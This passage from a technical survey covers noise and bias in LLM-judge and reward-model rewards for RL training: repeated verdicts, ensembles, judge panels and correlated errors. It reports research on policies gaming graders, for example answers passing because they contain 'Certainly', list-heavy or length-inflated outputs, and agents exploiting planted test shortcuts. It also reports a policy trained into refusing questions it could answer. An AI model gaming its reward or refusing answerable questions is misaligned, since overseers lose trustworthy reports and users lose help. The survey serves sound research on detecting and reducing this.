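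This rule minimizes the largest error, which is a different goal from minimizing the average. Take three answers whose scores have variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and a budget of 12 verdicts:

| Verdicts per answer | Largest expected squared error | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1, 1 and 10, in proportion to variance | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2, 2 and 8, roughly in proportion to standard deviation | 0.125 | 0.075 |

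The middle row cuts the largest error by more than half but doesn't change the average error, whatever the variances are. A training update combines many rollouts, so the average probably matters more than the largest error, and the bottom row is the better choice.

In tests on 1,000 answers, Saha and colleagues' method had about the same largest error with 50,000 verdicts as an equal split had with 100,000. They measured error against the judge's own average score, so the saving applies only to random error. Their method used about 20 verdicts per answer to estimate the variances. A training run limited to two or three verdicts per rollout would have none left to redistribute, so it would need variance estimates from elsewhere, such as earlier rollouts on the same prompt.

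Another approach predicts from the text whether a verdict needs repeating. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked each judge the same question in five wordings and took the majority verdict. They trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority. If it predicts a match, the judge stops after one call. By their calculation, this cuts the average number of calls from 4.2 to 2.0.

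The true saving is probably smaller. The classifier recognizes 69% of the cases in which one call is enough, but the calculation applies this rate to all cases. On tasks scored on a scale, the first verdict matched the shared verdict only 44% of the time. Using that figure and the 15% of unstable cases that the classifier wrongly marks as needing one call gives about 3.0 calls, a saving of 30% instead of 53%.

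However, changing the wording can reduce an error that repeating the same prompt cannot. With a fixed prompt and almost no randomness, the judges' agreement with themselves was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across the five wordings, average agreement was 0.40 or lower. A judge's dependence on one wording is a bias when the wording is fixed, but using several wordings turns it into variation that averaging can reduce. Subasic and colleagues did not compare the five wordings with five identical requests, so it is unclear how much the new wordings contributed. In GRPO, all rollouts in a group should get the same wordings, or differences in the prompt will look like differences in quality.

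All of these methods look for verdicts that vary, so they can miss mistakes that a judge makes consistently. Lail and Markham tested how well the spread of a small judge's scores predicted its mistakes. The spread scored 0.60 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

### More verdicts or more rollouts

Compute spent on a second verdict could pay for more rollouts instead, which also average out the judge's noise because each update draws on more of them. The better choice depends on how noisy the judge is and how expensive a verdict is. Let v be the variance of repeated verdicts on one rollout, divided by the variance of the true average scores among rollouts for the same prompt. With c as the cost of a rollout and g as the cost of a verdict, the noise in the update on a fixed budget is roughly proportional to

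(1 + v ÷ m) × (c + mg)

The left factor falls with more verdicts and the right one rises. The product is smallest at

m = √(v × c ÷ g)

The table gives the best whole number of verdicts for different starting shares.

| Judge's noise (v) | Grading share 5% | Grading share 18% | Grading share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.81 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The middle row comes from Yagubyan's data. When his judges scored answers one at a time, 55.3% of the variance came from differences between questions and 44.7% from the judge changing its score, so v is 44.7 ÷ 55.3 = 0.81. At a grading share of 18%, getting a second verdict is only about 8% better than spending the same compute on more rollouts. At a grading share of 50%, a single verdict with more rollouts is better.

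That split describes an evaluation of fixed answers, and training could look quite different, because GRPO's advantages depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt. In Yagubyan's data, the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60. This suggests a much higher v and a need for more verdicts, but he had deliberately matched the answers in quality. A developer can measure v by grading a few hundred rollouts twice, with several rollouts per prompt. Half the average squared difference between the two verdicts estimates the judge's variance. Subtracting this from the variance of single verdicts within each group leaves the variance among rollouts.

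If the judge's software can reuse its reading of the rollout, extra verdicts take less compute and the best number of verdicts per rollout rises. The formula also understates the value of extra rollouts, because they can come from new prompts and it omits the benefit of covering a wider range of problems. Neither extra verdicts nor extra rollouts reduce bias, which the formula does not include.

### Repetition against a policy that has found a bias

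Asking the same judge several times does not reduce the average benefit of a trick that fools it. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, one grader passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and it would pass such an answer on the hundredth attempt just as it did on the first. Repetition also leaves the benefit unchanged when a trick works only some of the time. If the trick raises the judge's average score by half a point, it raises the average of sixteen verdicts by half a point too, so the policy has the same incentive to learn it.

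Repeating the judgment might even speed up exploitation. Random errors in the reward slow learning, so reducing them could let the policy learn an exploit in fewer steps. This is an inference from how the algorithm works, and confirming it would take training runs.

Averaging several verdicts can reduce one kind of exploitation, in which a policy can gain reward from answers that the judge scores inconsistently. Suppose a rollout earns a reward only if its score is at least 8. An answer whose scores average 7, with a standard deviation of 1, earns the reward on 16% of single verdicts. If the developer averages four verdicts before applying the threshold, that answer earns the reward only 2% of the time. But averaging also raises the chance that an overrated answer with an average score of 8.5 earns the reward, from 69% to 84%.

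The experiments in this section mostly used fixed answers, so they can't show how repetition affects a policy that adapts to the judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues name reinforcement learning as future work. Kwok and colleagues trained policies with their verifier's scores, but they did not vary the number of verdicts or look for exploitation. In their mathematics run, an 8-billion-parameter policy earned a reward for correct answers plus the verifier's score for its reasoning, weighted by 0.1. With the verifier's score included, training took about 10% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy.

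Kwok and colleagues added the verifier's score for groups in which every final answer is wrong, so in those groups the verifier's score for the reasoning determines the whole update. The score's low weight does little to limit its effect there if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales the differences back up. A bias in the verifier would therefore matter most on problems that the policy cannot yet solve, as a false pass would, and running the same verifier again would not remove the bias.

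## Combining several reward models

A reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a developer needs another model to get a second estimate of the answer's quality. Developers usually train several reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data, and then combine the scores into one reward. This *ensemble* can block an exploit that one member scores too high, as long as the other members score it correctly.

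### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for J models that give an answer the scores r₁ to r_J:

mean = (r₁ + … + r_J) ÷ J

worst case = the lowest of r₁ to r_J

variance-penalized score = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between the models' scores and their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement lowers an answer's combined score. The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with five models and λ = 0.5.

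| | A: a good answer | B: a trick that fools model 1 | C: a trick that fools all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 | 6.0, 1.5, 1.2, 1.4, 1.4 | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Model 1 alone | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Worst case | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Variance-penalized | 1.99 | 0.58 | 3.00 |

Averaging cuts B's lead over A from 4 points to 0.3, but B still wins. Taking the worst case or penalizing variance puts B last. No rule helps with C, because all five models make the same mistake, so there is no disagreement to penalize.

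The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, so the same λ would penalize disagreement ten times as heavily relative to the scores. Some researchers avoid this problem by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

The worst-case rule can also fail when the reward models' scores have different baselines. Preference data only show which of two answers to a prompt is better, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. If one of five models scores every answer 10 points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model, and the developer runs five models but uses only one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the two scores in each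 pair centred near zero. With GRPO, a developer could also subtract each model's average score for the group from its individual scores before combining the models, which takes almost no compute.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the reference judge. They trained five reward models per ensemble on answers to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels, because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

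They first tested the ensembles without training the policy, which wrote up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. The ensemble picked the answer with the highest combined score. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization (the fall in the reference score that Gao and colleagues had measured), but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the final reference score was about 30% higher for ensembles than for a single model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

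In reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Both stopped it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimization took a KL penalty 20 times as strong, and the policy improved much less.

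Disagreement among the ensemble members during training helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Training on the mean had let the policy shift towards answers that some members overrated.

A disagreement penalty can also catch bad answers that a KL penalty misses. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that the KL penalty on a bad answer is weak, or even negative, if the trained policy is no more likely to write it than the starting policy was. A disagreement penalty can still lower the reward for that answer if the reward models' scores for it differ.

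Coste and colleagues report that testing the ensembles took about 700 A100-hours. This covered generating 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scoring them with the small reward models and the reference judge. Each of the 12.5 million answers therefore took about 0.2 A100-seconds. The ensemble accounted for little of this compute. Its five models have 44 million parameters each, or 220 million in total, which is less than 3% of the combined size of the policy and the reference judge, and those two models also had to process every answer.

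### Different pretraining runs and the mistakes that remained

The five models in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether this shared starting point made the reward models too similar. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. With the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they could build ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

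The accuracy of the 25 models on ordinary test data typically varied by less than a percentage point. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 16 summaries. At the largest size, two models chose the same summary 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not.

The table shows how policies scored after PPO training, according to a larger reward model.

Each entry uses the mean of the reward models' scores and the KL penalty strength that worked best for that entry. Scores are comparable only within a task.

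| Size of each reward model | Task | One model | Five, same pretraining run | Five, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | Summaries | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 |
| 770 million | Summaries | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | Summaries | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 220 million | Dialogue | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 770 million | Dialogue | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | Dialogue | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

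Ensembles of models from different pretraining runs scored best in every row, though sometimes by very little. The table also allows a rough comparison at equal compute, which matters more for a grading budget. Five models of 220 million parameters need more operations per answer than one of 770 million, yet they did worse on both tasks, and far worse on summaries. Five models of 770 million need about 28% more operations than one of 3 billion. When the five came from different pretraining runs, they beat the larger model on summaries and roughly matched it on dialogue, but when they shared a run, they did worse on both tasks. A developer with small reward models should therefore try a larger one before building an ensemble.

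Eisenstein and colleagues found that the rule for combining scores mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. In most of their tests where the ensemble chose among finished answers, taking the mean score was the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. More cautious rules than the mean did slightly better only for smaller reward models on summaries. This may explain why the two experiments differed, because small models trained on noisy labels disagree more, so a penalty for disagreement has more to correct.

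Even ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs did not eliminate exploitation, because policies learned behaviors that all five members rewarded. Policies trained for helpful dialogue came to use lists in about half of their answers, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

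Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to answers far from the training data, where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Adding a sixth model of the same kind would probably not help.

The reference judge can have the same problem. The larger T5 model that scored the policies was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Using PaLM 2, which had not seen that data, to compare the answers revealed more exploitation.

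### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of J separate reward models needs J times the training compute, J times the memory for weights and J forward passes per rollout instead of one.

Training the reward models in an ensemble usually takes a manageable amount of compute if they all start from one pretrained model. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that training one reward model of 1.1 billion parameters took about an hour and training four took about four hours. Pretraining each model separately takes far more compute, and few developers would pretrain five language models just to grade another model's outputs.

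Memory limits can rule out an ensemble. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models of 7 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes, most of an 80-gigabyte GPU, before the policy and its training data are loaded. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, could not run PPO with three separate reward models of this size because all three had to be in memory during training.

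The forward passes take less compute than a judge that writes text. Fu and Xue scored a batch of 32 answers in 0.38 seconds with one model and 1.54 seconds with four. At that speed, grading 96,000 rollouts would take about 0.3 GPU-hours with one model and 1.3 with four, while Plesner and colleagues needed 14 GPU-hours for a rubric judge. The comparison is loose because the reward models were much smaller and the hardware and answers differed.

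Combining larger reward models adds more compute. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the grading share, a reward model as large as the policy adds about a quarter to the operations for generating and training on a rollout, so five would more than double the total. GPU time increases by less, because reward models process finished text in parallel rather than generating it token by token.

### Cheaper ways to build one

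Researchers have tried to keep the benefit of several reward models while using less compute. The table compares the compute required for an ensemble of J members.

| Design | Training | Weights in memory | Forward passes per answer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | J models | J models | J | Nothing |
| Several heads on one backbone | About 1 model | About 1 | About 1 | Members share almost all their weights |
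| LoRA adapters | 1 model and J small adapters | Slightly over 1 | J | Members tend to be too similar |
| Averaged weights (WARM) | J models | 1 | 1 | Disagreement is no longer visible |
| Merged experts (UMM-RM) | About twice the time for 1 model | 1 | 1 | Disagreement is no longer visible |

**Several heads on one backbone.** In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads, the layers that output a reward model's score, on one network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores. In PPO training, this did about as well as three separate models, as measured by a 6.7-billion-parameter reference model. The shared network needed one pass over the preference data, while each separate model was trained for three, so training the shared network took roughly a ninth of the compute.

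The separate models in this comparison also came from one pretrained model, so the result is not evidence that extra heads can replace different pretraining runs. Each head is a linear function of the shared network's internal representation of the answer, and an average of linear functions is also linear. Averaging the heads therefore gives the same scores as one reward model with a single averaged head. Once the heads are trained, their disagreement affects the combined score only under a rule such as taking the lowest score or penalizing variance.

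Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's weights fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is often less than 1% of the original number. The members of an ensemble share the fixed weights, and each has its own adapter and head. This reduces memory use and training compute, but each member still needs its own forward pass because its adapter changes the inputs to later layers.

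Zhang and colleagues compared three adapters to three heads on a 7-billion-parameter model, averaging the predicted rewards in both cases. After PPO training, the policies scored 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with heads on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. The difference is only slightly larger than the reported uncertainty of about 0.1 on each score. Adapters alone did not work well on a network that had never learned to predict rewards, so the researchers first trained the whole network on part of the preference data.

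Zhai and colleagues found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar for their disagreement to indicate uncertainty well. They added a training term that pushes the adapters' weights apart, and subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from the reward. They report that subtracting the standard deviation was important for reducing overoptimization. The training term counters similarity between adapters, but all the members still inherit any errors the shared network has learned.

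**Averaged weights.** WARM (Ramé et al., 2024) trains several reward models and averages their weights, so only one model has to run during policy training. In practice, the reward models must be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because the weights of separately pretrained networks do not correspond to one another. WARM therefore cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, which Eisenstein and colleagues found helpful. It also cannot use a worst-case rule or a variance penalty, because these need several scores and the averaged model produces only one.

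**Merged experts.** Fu and Xue train eight experts together inside one language model, then merge them. Each expert starts as a copy of the model's feed-forward layers. One shared expert processes every token, and a small router selects two, four or six of the other seven. After training on preference pairs, Fu and Xue average the experts' weights into a single network of the original size. The shared expert counts for 75% of the average, and the other seven divide the rest in proportions tuned on 1,000 of the training pairs.

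The merged model was as fast as an ordinary reward model, while the version with separate experts took 2.4 times as long and an ensemble of four 4 times as long. In PPO training with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, the versions trained with four or six routed experts generally led to higher reference scores than WARM or ensembles using any of the three rules. The reference score still fell after its peak, so merging reduced exploitation but did not end it.

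The advantage over a plain average of four models was small when GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers. The version with six routed experts won 22% of the comparisons, lost 18% and tied the rest, and the version with four routed experts lost more often than it won. Results also depended on the shared expert's weight, and Fu and Xue saw clear exploitation when they lowered it to 10%. The reward models were also weak. On one test of helpfulness, the ordinary model chose the preferred answer only 45% of the time, which is below chance, and the best merged model reached 58%. The method may improve stronger reward models less.

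### Newer tests with models from different families

A developer can avoid paying for several pretraining runs by combining existing models from different companies.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on school maths problems with four small models: Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. Each model received a solution and a question about it, and the reward was the average log-probability that the four assigned to the answer "Yes". These are LLM judges, not reward models, but each needs only one forward pass and writes no text, so the compute is similar to that of a reward-model ensemble.

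The combined reward was smoother than a single model's, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as had happened with a single model.

This negative result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms is already a cautious rule. If three models give "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 68%, but averaging the logarithms gives 29%. One low score can therefore cancel most of the reward. However, one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so training could also change how that evaluator judged. Using the lowest score from three or four frozen outside models might have resisted exploitation for longer.

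Recent theory supports ensembles under narrower conditions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an imperfect reward also does well on the true one if the two rewards are close enough on average. It also considers reward models drawn independently from one distribution, such as those from repeated training runs, and derives how quickly their average approaches the distribution's mean as more are added. If every run produces a model that overrates lists, the average overrates them too, however many models the developer adds.

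The newer experiments did not test ensembles at the scale of current frontier models. Fu and Xue used reward models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the policy in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* had 4 billion. Stronger policies may find mistakes the reward models share sooner, but stronger reward models may make fewer of them. These experiments cannot show which effect is larger.

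## Panels of judges and the errors they share

Asking one judge several times removes only its random error. To remove its consistent mistakes as well, a developer can combine the verdicts of a *panel* of different LLM judges, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes. If the judges share their mistakes, as reward models in an ensemble often do, the extra verdicts use compute but add little protection.

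### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, treat each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose the errors of all J judges have the same variance σ², and let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors. At r = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 all the judges err by the same amount on every answer. The average of the J scores then has an error variance of

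σ² × (1 + (J − 1)r) ÷ J

J independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ J, so the panel does as well as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number of judges = J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)r)

When the correlation between judges' errors is r = 0.5, three judges count as 1.5 independent judges and ten count as 1.8. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 ÷ r, so no panel with this correlation can count as more than 2. Half of each judge's error variance comes from mistakes the whole panel shares, and averaging doesn't reduce that half.

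### How a search cancels the gain

Variance describes the error on a typical answer, but training favors the answers that a panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab study a simple version of this, in which a model writes K answers to a prompt and the panel picks the one with the highest average score. Let v be the variance of the panel's error. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance, the panel overrates the chosen answer on average by at most

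√(2v log K)

plus any constant amount by which it overrates every answer to that prompt. The constant doesn't affect which answer wins. On average, the true quality of the chosen answer falls short of the best available one by at most twice the square root.

The logarithm appears because large errors are rare. The chance of an error above t shrinks roughly like e^(−t² ÷ 2v), so the largest error among K answers is near the value of t where this chance equals 1 ÷ K, which is t = √(2v log K).

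An unlimited panel at r = 0.5 halves v compared with a single judge, but searching 256 answers instead of 16 doubles the other factor, log K. The bound is therefore 2.35σ both for one judge with 16 answers and for an unlimited panel with 256. A panel worth n effective judges loses its advantage over a single judge when the search grows from K answers to Kⁿ.

| Judges, at r = 0.5 | Effective number | Search that cancels the gain over one judge with 16 answers | Cost of the run if one verdict takes 18% of it |
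|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 answers | 1.00× |
| 3 | 1.5 | 64 | 1.36× |
| 5 | 1.67 | 102 | 1.72× |
| 10 | 1.82 | 155 | 2.62× |
| No limit | 2 | 256 | No limit |

The last column assumes that each extra judge uses as much compute as the first.

These figures compare upper bounds, which overstate the panel's advantage. If the errors are normally distributed and independent from one answer to the next, the largest of 16 errors averages 1.77σ for a single judge. A panel of unlimited size reaches that average at about 100 answers, rather than the 256 calculated from the bounds.

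This model also doesn't capture how a training run searches, because the policy changes in response to the scores. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to adaptive searches, but only if the panel's errors stay within the same limits whatever the search has already tried. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the judges. A policy that has learned a trick that exploits the judges' shared errors produces overrated answers routinely rather than by luck.

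### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

It is tempting to treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign and agreement as reassurance. Under the same assumptions, and with no consistent differences in how strict the judges are, the expected variance of the judges' scores around their average is

σ² × (1 − r) × (J − 1) ÷ J

As the correlation r between the judges' errors rises, the judges disagree less, but the error of the panel's average grows. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that the judges don't share, which averaging already reduces.

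Suppose three judges all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has overrated it by three points. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can show which case is true. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, because adding any amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

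To detect a shared error, a developer needs an *outside anchor*, a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the judges' scores, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a set of human labels. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests evidence such as the web address the agent reached or a confirmed database transaction, but cautions that these checks can also be incomplete or gamed.

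When a noisy anchor is wrong about an answer, all the judges seem to err together, so the anchor's noise looks exactly like an error the judges share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two anchors with unrelated errors solves this problem. The developer measures the judges' errors against each anchor separately, then computes the covariance between the two sets of measurements, in which the anchors' noise cancels out.

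This worked in simulation, where the estimate came within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625. Good pairs of anchors are harder to find in practice. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned graders from different model families, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Developers most need judges for open-ended tasks, where the two anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

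Gupta and Joshi review training experiments that show how an anchor can help. In some of these experiments, the policy's own rollouts act as the panel, and the reward goes to the final answer that most of them give. In one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Another method, *JURY-RL*, also checks the majority answer with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The three policies trained this way did about as well as policies trained with the true answers. One averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, against 35.56 with the true answers.

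### Mean, majority and unanimous votes

A developer must also choose how to turn the panel's verdicts into a reward. Suppose each of three judges passes 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The developer can reward the share of judges that pass the answer (the mean), require two passes (a majority) or require all three (unanimity).

In the table's first case, the judges err independently. In the second, half of each judge's errors are shared, so 10% of wrong answers fool all three judges and all three reject 5% of right answers. Each judge's error rates are the same in both cases. The figures for the mean are the average share of the reward that a wrong answer earns and a right answer loses.

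| Rule | Wrong answers passed, independent errors | Right answers lost, independent errors | Wrong answers passed, half of errors shared | Right answers lost, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Mean of three | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity | 0.8% | 27.1% | 10.1% | 19.2% |

Averaging the judges' scores makes the reward less noisy but doesn't change the average benefit of a false pass. A majority vote reduces both false passes and false failures, even when the judges share half of their errors. Requiring a unanimous vote works very well against false passes if the judges' errors are independent, but false passes become 12 times as common if the judges share half of their errors. A unanimous panel then passes almost as many wrong answers as a majority vote and rejects more than three times as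 many right ones.

Training can make this worse. If the policy learns a trick that fools every judge and uses it in half of its wrong answers, every voting rule will pass at least half of them.

Requiring a unanimous pass still makes sense when different tricks fool different judges and false passes are the main danger, as in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues. It can also take less compute than the panel size suggests, because grading can stop at the first rejection. If errors are independent, three judges called in turn give an average of 1.24 verdicts on a wrong answer and 2.71 on a right one. But rejecting right answers does the most harm where successes are rare. Hu and colleagues describe interface tasks that give a single reward after 50 to 200 steps, so a false rejection there can waste a long, compute-heavy rollout.

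Adding weak judges to a strong one can make a majority vote worse than the strong judge alone. Gupta and Joshi cite tests from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* in which each answer was only a single symbol or a generic opening to a line of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. If these rates apply to the same set of answers, Llama and Qwen must both have accepted at least 47% of the set (80.6 + 66.8 − 100 = 47.4). A majority vote of all three would then also accept at least 47%, over three times as many as GPT-4o alone.

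Afrin and Shihab tested several rules for choosing among real answers. A very small model wrote 32 solutions to each school maths problem, and five graders scored them. Ranking solutions by their average score selected a correct one on 10.0% of the 120 test problems. Ranking by the lowest score or penalizing disagreement each selected one on 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The single grader that had looked best beforehand selected a correct solution on 7.5%, but this gap was also within the margin of error. A panel of five beat the average single grader by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the comparison may not hold for stronger policies.

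### Measured correlation between judges

Whether a panel is worth its compute depends on r, which Kohli (2026) measured for nine models from seven developers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, and counted a judge as wrong when it differed from the human majority.

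The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and five were equivalent to 1.96. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

| Test | Effective number of judges, out of 9 | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
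|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Finding the best single judge requires correct labels, so the comparison with the panel in the last column is slightly unfair. Still, it suggests that labeling a few hundred answers and choosing one judge may be a better use of resources than running nine. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large judges. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible because the earlier paper compared panels with the average judge, not the best one.

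Choosing judges from different companies helped surprisingly little. On the first dataset, the correlation was only 0.047 higher for two judges from the same developer than for two from different developers. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points and required one-ninth fewer verdicts.

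All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Methods that weight judges by their estimated reliability closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, except for one unstable method that did better on one test and worse on another.

Some of the measured correlation may come from the labels, since noisy labels can make judges appear to share errors. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagree about. But the panel was worth only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and even less on RewardBench, where the correct choices are fixed. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are well behind current ones, so developers should measure the error correlation, r, on their own judges.

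*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which Kohli cites, compared more than 350 models and found that they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports that mistakes by models from different developers are becoming more similar.

Errors can also repeat across the rollouts in a GRPO group. Xin measured the correlation between one program's grading errors on eight answers to the same maths problem. It was 0.53 for answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 0.66, in partial data, for answers from a 7-billion-parameter one. By the same formula, eight rollouts average out grading errors only as well as 1.7 and 1.4 independent ones, respectively. Gupta and Joshi note that part of this correlation may arise because a hard problem can make errors more likely on every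 rollout. The correlation is less harmful than correlation between judges, since GRPO cancels out a mistake that affects the whole group equally. Still, it suggests that extra rollouts average out grading errors better when they come from new prompts.

### When two judges agree on a cheating agent

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raised the public test score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then judged whether each agent's submission had exploited the test. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. A third judge from another developer, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them about as often.

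The judges agreed partly because they could see each submission's score on the hidden data, and a large drop from the public score usually settled whether it had cheated. In two of the three tasks, they agreed on about 97% of runs. The third task had no real pattern to learn, so the judges had to decide whether a small gain was just noise. They agreed on 86.4% of those runs, but both mostly found no cheating, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

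The researchers also collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases. Each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 usable cases, or 76%. Where both judges agreed, they matched it in 18 of 23, or 78%. On these cases, a verdict shared by both judges was barely more reliable than a single judge's. The sample is small, so the 78% has a wide approximate 95% interval, from 58% to 90%. It is also not random, so it provides little evidence of the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

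### A jury as the training reward

Few researchers have tested a panel as the reward in reinforcement learning. Yue and Vance tested one in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), while studying what policies learn from their graders. They trained two policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5.

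The judges didn't see the correct answers. Lenient judges trained the policies to answer everything, so the researchers also tested strict ones that accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. One of these, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included only 12 such capitals that the Llama policy got right, and the judge rejected 11 of them. After training, the policy refused to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before, even though none of those questions had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it had refused.

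To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The Llama policy refused 31% of the unseen former capitals it knew when all 12 answers were accepted, 85% when four were rejected, and 97% when all 12 were rejected.
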